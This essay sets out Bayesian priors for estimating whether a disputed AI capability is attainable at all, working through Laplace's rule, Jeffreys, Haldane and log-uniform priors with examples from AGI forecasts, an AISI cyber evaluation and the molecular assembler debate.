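# Priors over whether a dangerous AI capability is attainable at all

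## What it means for an AI capability to be attainable

Some of the capabilities that matter most in forecasts of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have never appeared in any AI system, and experts disagree about whether any system could have them. Anyone estimating the risk must therefore assign a probability that such a capability is impossible. The record of past failures helps, but only after the forecaster has chosen a starting probability, which statisticians call a prior. When nobody has ever seen the capability, the choice of prior can change a risk estimate by a factor of ten or more, even with the same record of failures.

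A capability is attainable if it is possible to build some AI system that has it, at any date and at any cost. The definition mentions cost because some definitions of a capability include a price. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A program that did all this at a thousand times a human's wage would not be AGI by Davidson's definition, but it would show that the abilities are attainable.

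### Four claims behind the word "possible"

People who call an AI capability possible may mean any of four things:

- the laws of physics permit what the AI system would have to do;
- the capability is attainable, so that someone could build an AI system that has it;
- an AI system that has it will exist by a given date;
- a particular model shows it in a particular test.

Each claim on the list implies those above it and none of those below (provided the date falls after the test). The probabilities can therefore never rise from top to bottom. For the date, the relation is a simple product:

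P(exists by the date) = P(attainable) × P(exists by the date, if attainable)

A forecaster who thinks a capability has a 60% chance of being attainable, and a 25% chance of arriving by 2035 if it is, gives it a 15% chance overall of arriving by 2035. A second forecaster who is certain it is attainable, but expects the work to take a long time, can give the same 15%. For later dates, the second forecaster's estimate can rise towards 100%, but the first's cannot exceed 60%.

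All four claims are now true of the ability to complete a long simulated network attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model, made by Anthropic, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three runs establish all four claims, but only for the capability as AISI defined it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

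We can conclude much less from the seven incomplete runs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the philosophical account in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that has a capability can still fail a run because of a poor prompt or a tight budget. AISI stopped its runs at 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and expected more tokens to help. A later model may also succeed where an earlier one could not. Mythos Preview failed a different AISI simulation, which involved industrial equipment, and a newer version completed it a month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

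Designing self-replicating molecular machinery lies at the other extreme. No AI system has done it. Living cells are machinery of this kind, so physics allows some version of it, but scientists dispute whether physics allows an engineered version, which would position reactive molecules mechanically and could build more machines like itself. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Eric Drexler, who proposed such devices, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued that precise chemistry needs something very like an enzyme, that known enzymes work only in water, and that a machine that depends on water could not make steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices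 would bring the molecules together, and control over position would prevent most unwanted reactions.

Neither man had a working device as evidence, and later reviewers could not settle the question. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) describes such proposals as hard to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated. In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of its feasibility, although its interviewees mostly found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still describe the field as being in its early stages.

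Even if Drexler is right about the physics, it is uncertain whether an AI system could produce a working design. Modelling can show that a structure would be stable, but this, as the National Research Council put it, "does not tell one how to build it". Finding a way to build it might require experiments with tools that do not yet exist, and it may be that no amount of computation could replace those experiments. It is even less certain when the technology might be developed. Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, suggested to Open Philanthropy that people might develop it within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on the route. The other three interviewees expected a version advanced enough to be dangerous to take longer. That decade is over, but this does not show that the forecast was wrong unless the investment and agreement happened.

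Nobody can properly score a design for a machine that nobody has the tools to make, so this capability has hardly been tested. Having no successes in almost no attempts is much weaker evidence of impossibility than a long run of genuine failures would be.

### Credence, trials and the success probability

Whether a capability is attainable is a yes-or-no fact. Since the definition sets no date, no future event will change the answer, but people do not know what it is. A probability of 40% for "yes" is therefore a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, rather than a frequency. Similarly, someone who has never looked up the thousandth decimal digit of π can sensibly give a credence of one in ten to its being a 7, although the digit is fixed. Davidson describes the probabilities in his AGI forecast the same way, as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

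Credences still depend on evidence. A prior is the credence before a given body of evidence and a posterior is the credence after it, so the same credence can be both. Davidson's forecast is a prior for a reader who goes on to study how AI research is progressing. It is technically also a posterior, as he points out, because it already takes into account that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

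To count failures as evidence, a forecaster must first define a trial, meaning one opportunity for the capability to appear. Davidson mainly uses a calendar year of research, but also uses a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years or computing power that have gone into AI. In a laboratory, a trial might be one run of a test. The success probability, θ, is the unknown chance that a single trial succeeds, and it is exactly 0 if the capability is impossible.

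If θ is 0.1, the long-run frequency of success is about one in ten trials. But the forecaster does not know θ and can only spread credence over its possible values.

The model keeps θ the same from trial to trial, which Davidson concedes is unrealistic. He compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The sequential model gave a much lower chance of success in the next trial in the early years, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of 2. Estimating attainability also requires choosing what counts as a trial. If an AI model lacks a skill needed for a test, ten runs of that test will all fail for the same reason, and those failures are much weaker evidence about what a different system could do. A year of research or a new generation of AI models is a better unit for a trial, although it leaves the forecaster with far fewer trials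 to count.

### Ten failures, worked through

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% probability to the capability being impossible and a 50% probability to each trial having a 10% chance of success. Ten trials then fail.

If the capability is impossible, ten failures were certain. If θ is 0.1, each trial fails with probability 0.9, so ten in a row fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Bayes' rule revises credences by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1.

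| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of ten failures | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (θ = 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.74 |
| 10% per trial (θ = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.174 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.674, and 0.500 divided by 0.674 is about 0.74, so ten failures have raised the probability of "impossible" from 50% to about 74%. The chance that the next trial succeeds has dropped from 5% to 2.6% (26% of 10%), and the chance of a success at any time in the future has dropped from 50% to 26%. A single success at any point would have reduced the probability of "impossible" to zero. With more failures, it would get closer to 100% but never reach it.

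Most of the movement came from the choice of 10% as the rival hypothesis. With a smaller positive θ, and even odds as before, the same ten failures achieve much less:

| θ if the capability is possible | Probability of ten failures | "Impossible" after ten failures | Failures needed to reach 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.349 | 74% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.904 | 53% | about 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.990 | 50.2% | about 1,050 |
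| 1 in a million | 0.99999 | 50.0% | about 1.05 million |

As a rule of thumb, it takes on the order of 1/θ failures to distinguish a positive θ from θ = 0. Ten failures are decent evidence against a one-in-ten chance of success, but almost no evidence against a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Treating a very small θ as zero can be a sensible convention within one model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it has some tiny chance of producing almost any text by luck, including a correct molecular design. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which deals with how language models learn to reason, sets a tiny bound below which a model's success at a task counts as statistically impossible, and a higher bound above which the model can solve the task reliably. A risk forecaster cannot adopt this convention so easily, because the number of future trials may be very large. If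 θ is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one success in a thousand further trials is about 63%, compared with zero if θ = 0.

### Spreading credence over many values

A forecaster seldom has just two values of θ in mind. The usual tool for spreading credence over all the values between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution, a family of curves in which the density at θ is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The two settings a and b have a homely reading. They are counts of imaginary earlier results, a virtual successes and b virtual failures. To update, the forecaster adds the real results to the imaginary ones. The probability that the next trial succeeds is always the share of successes in the combined count, so after n real failures and no success it is

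a / (a + b + n)

With n = 0, this is the first-trial probability, the chance of success before any failures. The larger the virtual counts, the more slowly real failures lower the estimate. With 1 virtual success and 99 virtual failures, the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, and after 100 real failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1 in 200. If both virtual counts are halved, the first-trial probability is still 1 in 100, but it takes only 50 failures to reach 1 in 200.

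How to choose the first-trial probability is disputed. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method on the forum LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson agrees at least that the first-trial probability is the hardest input to pin down, and finds that it affects his results more than any other. The objection matters most for capabilities with few trials behind them, because the real failures have barely begun to outweigh the imaginary ones in the prior.

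The beta distribution also gives no probability to θ being exactly 0, as long as a and b are both above zero. Anyone who uses it therefore assumes that the capability is attainable and that enough trials are certain to produce it. A forecaster who starts with half a virtual success and nine and a half virtual failures gives the first trial a 5% chance of success, as does the one who gave even odds to "impossible" and "10% per trial". After ten failures, their estimates for the next trial are still close, at 2.5% and 2.6% respectively. But the first forecaster must still be certain that unlimited trials would eventually produce a success, while the second puts the chance at 26%.

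A short run of failures won't show which prior is right. The priors differ in how they treat values of θ at and near zero, and forecasters have three main ways of handling those values. The uniform prior, from which Laplace's rule of succession follows, is the beta distribution with one virtual success and one virtual failure, so it presupposes that success is possible. The Haldane prior sets both virtual counts to zero to leave open whether success is possible. A mixture prior assigns a separate probability to θ = 0, as Davidson does when he reserves 10 to 20% for AGI being impossible. After n failures and no successes, the three priors give different probabilities that a success will come soon, and that one will ever come.

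## The uniform prior, which assumes that success is possible

Giving every value of θ between 0 and 1 the same credence leads to a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) call it the oldest Bayesian account of how to reason from repeated results, after Thomas Bayes's own.

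Laplace used the uniform prior to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises. The share of past days with a sunrise is 100%, but three sunrises hardly justify certainty about a fourth. Estimating from past frequency alone would likewise put the chance of an AI capability at zero after a single failed test.

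### Deriving the rule

The rule can be derived without calculus by picturing a pin stuck at random into a line from 0 to 1. The pin's position, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, so θ has a uniform prior. Each trial is another random point on the line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the pin, which happens with probability θ.

After n trials the line holds n + 1 points, counting the pin, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. The forecaster knows how many points lie to the left of the pin but not how wide the gaps are. Random points are equally likely to fall in any order, so the next one has the same chance of landing in each gap. If s trials have succeeded, s points lie to the left of the pin, and so do s + 1 of the gaps. The probability that the next trial succeeds is therefore

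(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes it is 1/(n + 2).

This is the ordinary share of successes, except that the uniform prior adds one virtual success and one virtual failure to the count. Actually seeing one of each would show that both can happen, because a success rules out θ = 0 and a failure rules out θ = 1. *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argues conversely that someone who knows a trial can go either way may reason as if they had already seen one success and one failure.

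Knowing that success is possible rules out a success rate θ of zero, but it doesn't justify a uniform prior, under which very low rates are unlikely. The uniform prior gives only a 1% probability to θ being below 1 in 100, and a one-in-a-million probability to θ being below one in a million. A forecaster who adopts it for a disputed capability assumes both that the capability is attainable and that it is probably not very hard to attain.

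### Why success becomes certain

The pin also gives the probability of a long run of failures. All n trials fail only if the pin is the leftmost of the n + 1 points, which has probability 1/(n + 1). All n + m trials fail with probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after n failures, the next m trials fail as well:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After ten failures, the chance that the next eleven trials all fail is 11/22, or one half. The chance is 10% for the next 99 trials and 1% for the next 1,089. It approaches 0 as the number of further trials grows, however many failures came before. The forecaster is therefore certain before the first trial that success will come eventually, and remains certain after any number of failures.

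In 1847 Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work on probability in England, considered a case in which 100 instances have all turned out the same way and 1,000 remain. Under the uniform prior, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the rest all agreeing with the first hundred, and De Morgan admitted that this contradicts "all our notions". He still accepted the mathematics. He argued that people expect a run to continue partly because they believe that nature follows uniform laws, and that Laplace's rule leaves this belief out. He therefore treated the rule's probabilities as minima, which other knowledge could raise.

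Harold Jeffreys wrote in 1939 that the low confidence the rule gives in further agreement "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that a general law needs some prior probability of its own to account for the confidence scientists have in such laws, and that the uniform prior gives it none.

Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, about 2 × 10¹⁸ cases, and found no exceptions. Laplace's rule would still give about a 50% chance of an exception among the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers, and a 100% chance of one eventually. Wagenmakers and colleagues, however, think it highly unlikely that the conjecture is false.

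"No AI system will ever do this" is a general law of the same kind. De Morgan's defence works for a forecaster who has separate evidence about attainability and adds it afterwards. But forecasters usually just put the failures into the formula and report the result. For a capability like designing self-replicating molecular machinery, this settles the dispute between Drexler and Smalley without considering the chemistry.

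### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AGI in 2021, mainly to show the rule's flaws. He counted from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, and treated each calendar year as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of 16 more failures was 65/81, or 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

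The same rule must also apply in 1956, where its estimates are much less modest. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Even someone who knew nothing about computers could have seen that the first-year figure was too high, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. This early optimism also carries over into the later estimates. Under the uniform prior, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far. Starting with a lower first-trial probability gives a second reason.

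Davidson illustrates the point with a new building. People know before construction starts that most buildings last for decades. But once the building has stood for a month, someone who reasons as Laplace did gives it even odds of standing for another month or so.

His other objection concerns the definition of a trial. The chance of at least one success in the first m trials is m/(m + 1), so the answer depends on how finely the forecaster slices the calendar. For the first ten years of AI research:

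| Length of one trial | Trials in ten years | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 | 83% |
| One year | 10 | 91% |
| One month | 120 | 99% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. A prior cannot be uniform over both the monthly chance and the yearly chance. If every monthly chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, most of the corresponding yearly chances are close to 1, because a year contains twelve monthly opportunities.

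A long record of failures almost removes this problem. By the end of 2020 the monthly version had 768 failures, and it gives the same 20% chance of success in the following 16 years as the yearly version. The two-year version gives 19.5%. But for a capability that nobody has tried to produce before today, the chance of success within a year would be 50% with yearly trials, 92% with monthly trials and 99.7% with daily trials. Disputed AI capabilities often have short records, so they are closer to this case.

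The estimate also depends on when counting starts. Davidson found that Laplace's rule gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count begins in 1800, with the industrial revolution, and 43% if it begins in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable.

### Lowering the first-trial probability

Davidson's repair keeps the beta distribution but lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability instead of accepting 50%. Call it 1/N, and let v be the number of virtual successes. There must then be vN virtual results in all, because v is one Nth of them. After n real failures the share of successes is v/(vN + n), which simplifies to

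1 / (N + n/v)

The two parts of the denominator separate the two reasons for doubt. N is how hard the task looked before anyone tried it, and n/v is what the failures have added. With one virtual success, the results for AGI are:

| First-trial probability | Chance within the first ten years | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/66 | 20% |
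| 1/50 | 17% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The failures cut Laplace's estimate for a single year by a factor of 33, but they barely change the estimate of someone who started at 1/1000. Davidson concluded that this weakens a common argument for scepticism, that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. In his framework, 64 failures cannot by themselves push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone with a lower figure must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

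The repair also deals with the problem of how to divide time into trials, as long as the forecaster sets the first-trial probability by estimating the chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose the chance of success in the first 20 years seems to be about 10%. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability is then 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones. Both give a 5.3% chance of success in the first ten years.

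Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which updates looked reasonable. With 0.1 virtual successes, someone who starts at 1/100 and sees 50 years of failure would drop to 1/600. He found this drop far too large, because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising when each trial has a 1/100 chance of success. With ten virtual successes, a century of failure would lower the estimate only to 1/110, a drop he found too small. He settled on a range from 0.5 to 1. When the first-trial probability is 1/300, the choice within this range makes little difference, since one virtual success gives a 4.2% chance of success by 2036 and half of one gives 3.6%.

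### Where 1/1000 to 1/100 came from

The result now depends on N, which no formula gives. Davidson looked for classes of past events that resemble the development of AGI and asked what first-trial probability would suit each class. He preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess.

The class he trusted most was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading assumes a 50% chance of success within 50 years, which gives a first-trial probability of about 1/50. His conservative reading assumes a 25% chance within a century, which gives 1/300. He thought it unreasonable to go below 1/3000, which would mean about a 3% chance in a hundred years of sustained effort.

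Two other reference classes lowered the estimate. The first was developments that transform work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two in history, weighted each year by how much technological progress it contained, and concluded that AGI's first-trial probability should be below 1/130. The second was transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build, of which there were about ten in 2020 by his count. If forecasters applied his method to all of them and gave each a high first-trial probability, they would have to expect several such transformations every decade. Keeping the expected number below one half in ten years requires a first-trial probability under about 1/100.

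The best data came from the class he considered least relevant, notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, had studied how long these stay open and found that an unsolved one has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. The class he trusted most also consists of *feasible* technologies, and his examples are projects that worked, which is a bigger problem for a capability whose attainability is in dispute. He tried to correct for this selection in the conservative estimate, and for AGI he could point out that most experts regard it as feasible in principle. Putting molecular machinery in that class would assume that it is feasible, which is what Drexler and Smalley disagreed about.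 A class that also included alchemy and perpetual motion would give a lower first-trial probability, but it is hard to say which failed projects belong in it.

### What the forecast left out

Davidson's forecasts rose when he defined trials by effort instead of time. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so he counted about two and a half times as many researcher-year trials in each year as he would have for a typical field. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power, though the last figure also reflects a later start to the count. Choosing between these definitions, unlike choosing between years and months, depends on one's view of what drives progress, so their forecasts do not converge as the record grows longer.

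In 2021 he combined these versions, set aside a small probability that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

These figures are historical forecasts. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on the effort going into AI and on whether AGI existed yet. He deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and how they worked. He also excluded researchers' forecasts of when AGI would arrive, along with any physical limits or theorems that might rule it out.

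He recognised that some of this evidence would lower the estimate and some would raise it. The systems of 2021 were so far from AGI that the probability for the next few years should have been lower than his framework gave. But expert surveys gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than he did.

The omission has become more serious with time, because a bare count of failures can only lower the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the five years from 2021 to 2025 lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 to 1/369, and would have done so whether AI had improved enormously or not at all. Laboratory tests have the same problem. In AISI's 32-step attack, a run that stops at step 2 and a run that stops at step 31 both count as one failure, although the second is much stronger evidence that the attack can be completed. A forecaster who has a measure of partial progress should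 use it, and treat the count of failures as a starting point.

### The Jeffreys prior, and the limits of the repair

The Jeffreys prior, another popular choice, starts with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. Its density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), so it rises towards θ = 0 and θ = 1. Davidson relates this shape to the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. The Jeffreys prior gives a 2% probability to θ being below 1 in 1,000, compared with 0.1% for the uniform prior.

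After repeated failures, the Jeffreys prior lowers the chance of success about twice as fast as the uniform prior does. After 64 failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/130, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 11%, compared with 20% under the uniform prior. But it shares the uniform prior's main defect of making early success too likely. It gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial and an 82% chance within the first ten years.

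The uniform and Jeffreys priors both imply that success is certain eventually. The chance that every trial fails falls towards 0 as the number of trials grows, reaching 1% after 99 trials under the uniform prior and after about 3,200 under the Jeffreys prior.

The same is true of every proper beta prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1. For any positive θ, however small, the chance of m failures in a row is (1 − θ)ᵐ, which approaches 0 as m grows. These priors give θ = 0 no probability, so the chance of m failures in a row, averaged over the prior, also approaches 0.

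Changing the first-trial probability, 1/N, and the number of virtual successes, v, can delay success for a very long time. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there is a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort. With half a virtual success, that chance is 12%, and there is still about a 1% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. But no positive values of v and 1/N can express the view that a capability has a 40% chance of being impossible. Eventual success stops being certain only when v reaches zero, and the distribution is then no longer proper.

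## Ignorance priors, which leave open whether success is possible

Setting both virtual counts to zero gives the Haldane prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). It is named after the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane, who also proposed a quite different prior that gives impossibility its own probability, as Wagenmakers and colleagues describe. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the Haldane prior describes the ignorance of someone who doesn't know whether both success and failure are possible, and that the uniform prior suits someone who knows they are.

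### The unlabelled jar

Jaynes imagines a chemist who finds a jar of an unknown compound and has no idea whether it dissolves in water. The chemist tests one small sample, and it dissolves. Anyone would now expect the rest of the jar to dissolve too. But under the uniform prior, the chance that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3, and the chance that the next 1,000 all dissolve is 2/1,002, or 0.2%.

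Jaynes thought the chemist's inference was justified, though not a proof, and he wanted a prior that would reproduce it. Harold Jeffreys had already suggested that such a prior would need more weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1. By the same reasoning, if the first sample fails to dissolve, the chemist expects all the others to fail. Applied to a disputed AI capability, this reasoning would make a single failed trial a strong reason to expect every other trial to fail.

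The example is flawed because the chemist isn't really ignorant. Chemists know that samples of the same compound nearly always behave alike, and this knowledge justifies much of the inference from one sample to the whole jar. De Morgan said Laplace's rule leaves out this kind of background belief.

AI systems are much less uniform than samples of a compound from the same jar. Repeated runs of one model on one task may be similarly uniform, but successive versions of a model are not, as AISI found with its industrial simulation.

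### Deriving the prior from a confused crowd

Besides the jar example, Jaynes argued from the rule that two problems with the same prior information call for the same prior probabilities, which few people would dispute. To apply the rule, he had to define "complete ignorance" of θ precisely.

He found a prior by imagining a large crowd of people who disagree about the chance of success. Each person has read different newspapers, which contradict one another, and reasons correctly from what they have read. The prior describes how opinions are spread across the crowd.

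Now everybody receives the same new piece of evidence. Let a be the probability of this evidence if the trial will succeed, divided by its probability if the trial will fail. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds of success, θ/(1 − θ), by a. Someone who started at θ therefore moves to

aθ / (1 − θ + aθ)

If the evidence is twice as likely before a success as before a failure, a is 2. People who started at 10% move to 18%, those at 50% to 67%, and those at 90% to 95%.

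Jaynes called the crowd completely ignorant if, as a whole, it learns nothing from any such evidence. Individuals change their minds, but the number of people in any range of opinion stays the same because as many people enter that range as leave it.

Multiplying everyone's odds by a adds ln a to everyone's log-odds. If the people stood along a line marked in log-odds, the evidence would move them all the same distance in the same direction. The crowd can look the same after every possible move only if people are spread evenly along the whole line.

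The last step is to convert this even spread on the log-odds line back into θ. A short distance d on that line covers a stretch of θ about θ(1 − θ)d wide, which is d/4 at θ = 0.5 and about d/100 at θ = 0.01. The same number of people therefore fall in shorter stretches of θ near 0 and 1, so their density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is the Haldane prior. Jaynes got the same result by solving a differential equation.

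The Haldane prior spreads probability evenly over the log-odds of success. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the total is infinite and the prior is improper. To get an idea of its shape, we can require the chance of success, θ, to lie at least 10⁻¹⁰ away from both 0 and 1. About 80% of the probability then falls below 0.01 or above 0.99. A forecaster with this prior expects trials to nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, and considers the two equally likely.

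### An answer only after the first success

Each success multiplies the density by θ, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − θ. One success and one failure therefore cancel the Haldane prior's denominator, θ(1 − θ), and leave the uniform prior, which is why Jaynes called the Haldane prior a "pre-prior".

Once there has been at least one success and one failure, the Haldane prior gives a proper posterior. After r successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is the observed frequency, f = r/n, and the standard deviation of θ is √(f(1 − f)/(n + 1)). AISI recorded three successes in ten trials on its simulated corporate network, which gives an estimate of 30% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

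| Results of ten trials | Haldane prior | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| 1 success | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| No successes | no answer | 4.5% | 8.3% |

After n failures and no successes, the density is proportional to (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹/θ. The area under 1/θ is about 2.3 between 0.1 and 1, and it is the same for each further factor of ten towards zero, so the total area is infinite. More failures do not make the area under the density finite, because they reduce the density only where θ is fairly large. A million failures hardly change the density where θ is below one in a billion, and the area there is still infinite.

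Jaynes saw this as a point in the prior's favour. He argued that nearly all the weight gathers at θ = 0, which matches the chemist's conclusion after one sample has failed to dissolve. But a probability is a share of a total, and a share of an infinite total has no definite value. Cutting the prior off at some very small θ and then moving the cut-off towards zero doesn't help, because the chance of success in any fixed number of further trials also shrinks towards zero, whether there has been one failure or a thousand.

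The Haldane prior gives a forecaster a usable estimate only after a first success, when the capability is already known to be attainable.

### Drawing from a finite population

One way to get an answer sooner is to assume a finite run of trials instead of an endless one. Zabell (1989) explains that the philosopher C. D. Broad treated Laplace's problem this way, replacing the unknown θ with the fraction of successes in the whole run.

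Jaynes's textbook, *Probability Theory*, uses an urn of N balls, R of them red, where drawing a red ball counts as a success. *Elementary parameter estimation*, a set of worked solutions to the textbook's chapter of that name, derives the urn version of the Haldane prior. If each ball has the same unknown chance θ of being red, and θ has the Haldane prior, the probability of R red balls is proportional to 1/(R(N − R)).

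Suppose that n draws produce no red ball, and that N is much larger than n. Each possible R then has a weight of roughly 1/R, reduced by the failures when R is a large share of N. The weights add up to about ln N, since that is roughly what 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N comes to. Multiplying each weight by the fraction of red balls, R/N, and adding up the results gives 1/n. The chance that the next ball is red is therefore about

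1 / (n ln N)

For ten failures and a population of ten billion, this shortcut gives 0.43%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior. The shortcut ignores the reduced weights for large R, and the full sum gives 0.48%. The estimate is not very sensitive to N, because squaring N only halves it. With a population of 100,000, for example, the shortcut gives 0.87%.

However, the repair has a serious limitation, because the forecaster must assume that the urn contains at least one red ball and is therefore certain to find one by drawing every ball. The weight 1/(R(N − R)) is infinite at R = 0, so the calculation in *Elementary parameter estimation* works only if that case is left out.

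In this respect the repair is more extreme than the prior it was meant to improve. A uniform prior over R gives the all-failure case a probability of 1/(N + 1), which rises to (n + 1)/(N + 1) after n failures. With ten failures and ten billion cases, the probability is about one in a billion. Zabell remarks that such probabilities are small in Broad's analysis, but they are above zero.

Leaving out R = 0 also assumes more than attainability. The urn would contain no red balls if the capability were impossible, or if it were possible but nobody produced it in N trials. For self-replicating machinery, leaving out R = 0 assumes both that Drexler was right about the physics and that some AI system will design the machinery.

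The repair does allow success to be extremely rare. After ten failures from a population of ten billion, it gives a 47% probability that at most one ball in a million is red, compared with about 0.001% under the uniform prior. But the forecaster still has to choose N, and it is hard to say how many years of research or how many AI systems the urn should hold.

### Setting a lower limit on θ

Instead of using the urn, a forecaster can set a lower limit on θ directly. After one failure, the Haldane density becomes 1/θ, which gives every order of magnitude of θ the same weight. Its total is infinite only because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude between 0 and 1. Cutting the density off at a small positive value, ε, gives the log-uniform prior, which is proper.

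Let L stand for ln(1/ε), which is the total area under 1/θ between ε and 1. The log-uniform density is then 1/(Lθ). For a given θ, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is equal to

θ × [1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − θ)² + … + (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹]

The θ in front cancels the θ in the density. Integrating the terms in the brackets from 0 to 1 gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/n, which sum to the harmonic number H(n). Starting the integral at ε instead of 0 makes almost no difference, as long as n is far smaller than 1/ε. The chance of at least one success in n trials is therefore about H(n)/L, and the chance that all n fail is about (L − H(n))/L.

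By the same reasoning as for the uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is about

(H(n + m) − H(n)) / (L − H(n))

For AGI, with 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 more years to 2036, H(64) is 4.74 and H(80) is 4.97. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, L is 23.03, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.222/18.28, or 1.2%. If ε is 10⁻⁴, L is 9.21, and the chance is 5%.

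| Lower limit ε | Chance on the first trial | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures | Probability that θ is below one in a million, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 11% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2.2% | 0.5% | 78% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.4% | 0.1% | 96% |

The rows differ only in the limit. The 64 failures roughly amount to removing the top two orders of magnitude from the prior, because a θ above 1 in 100 would probably have produced a success by now. That is half of a prior that covers four orders of magnitude, but only a fifth of one that covers ten.

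The gap between the priors is wider for a capability with a shorter record. After ten failures, the uniform prior gives a 48% chance of success in the next ten trials. The log-uniform prior gives 11% with a limit of 10⁻⁴ and 3.3% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

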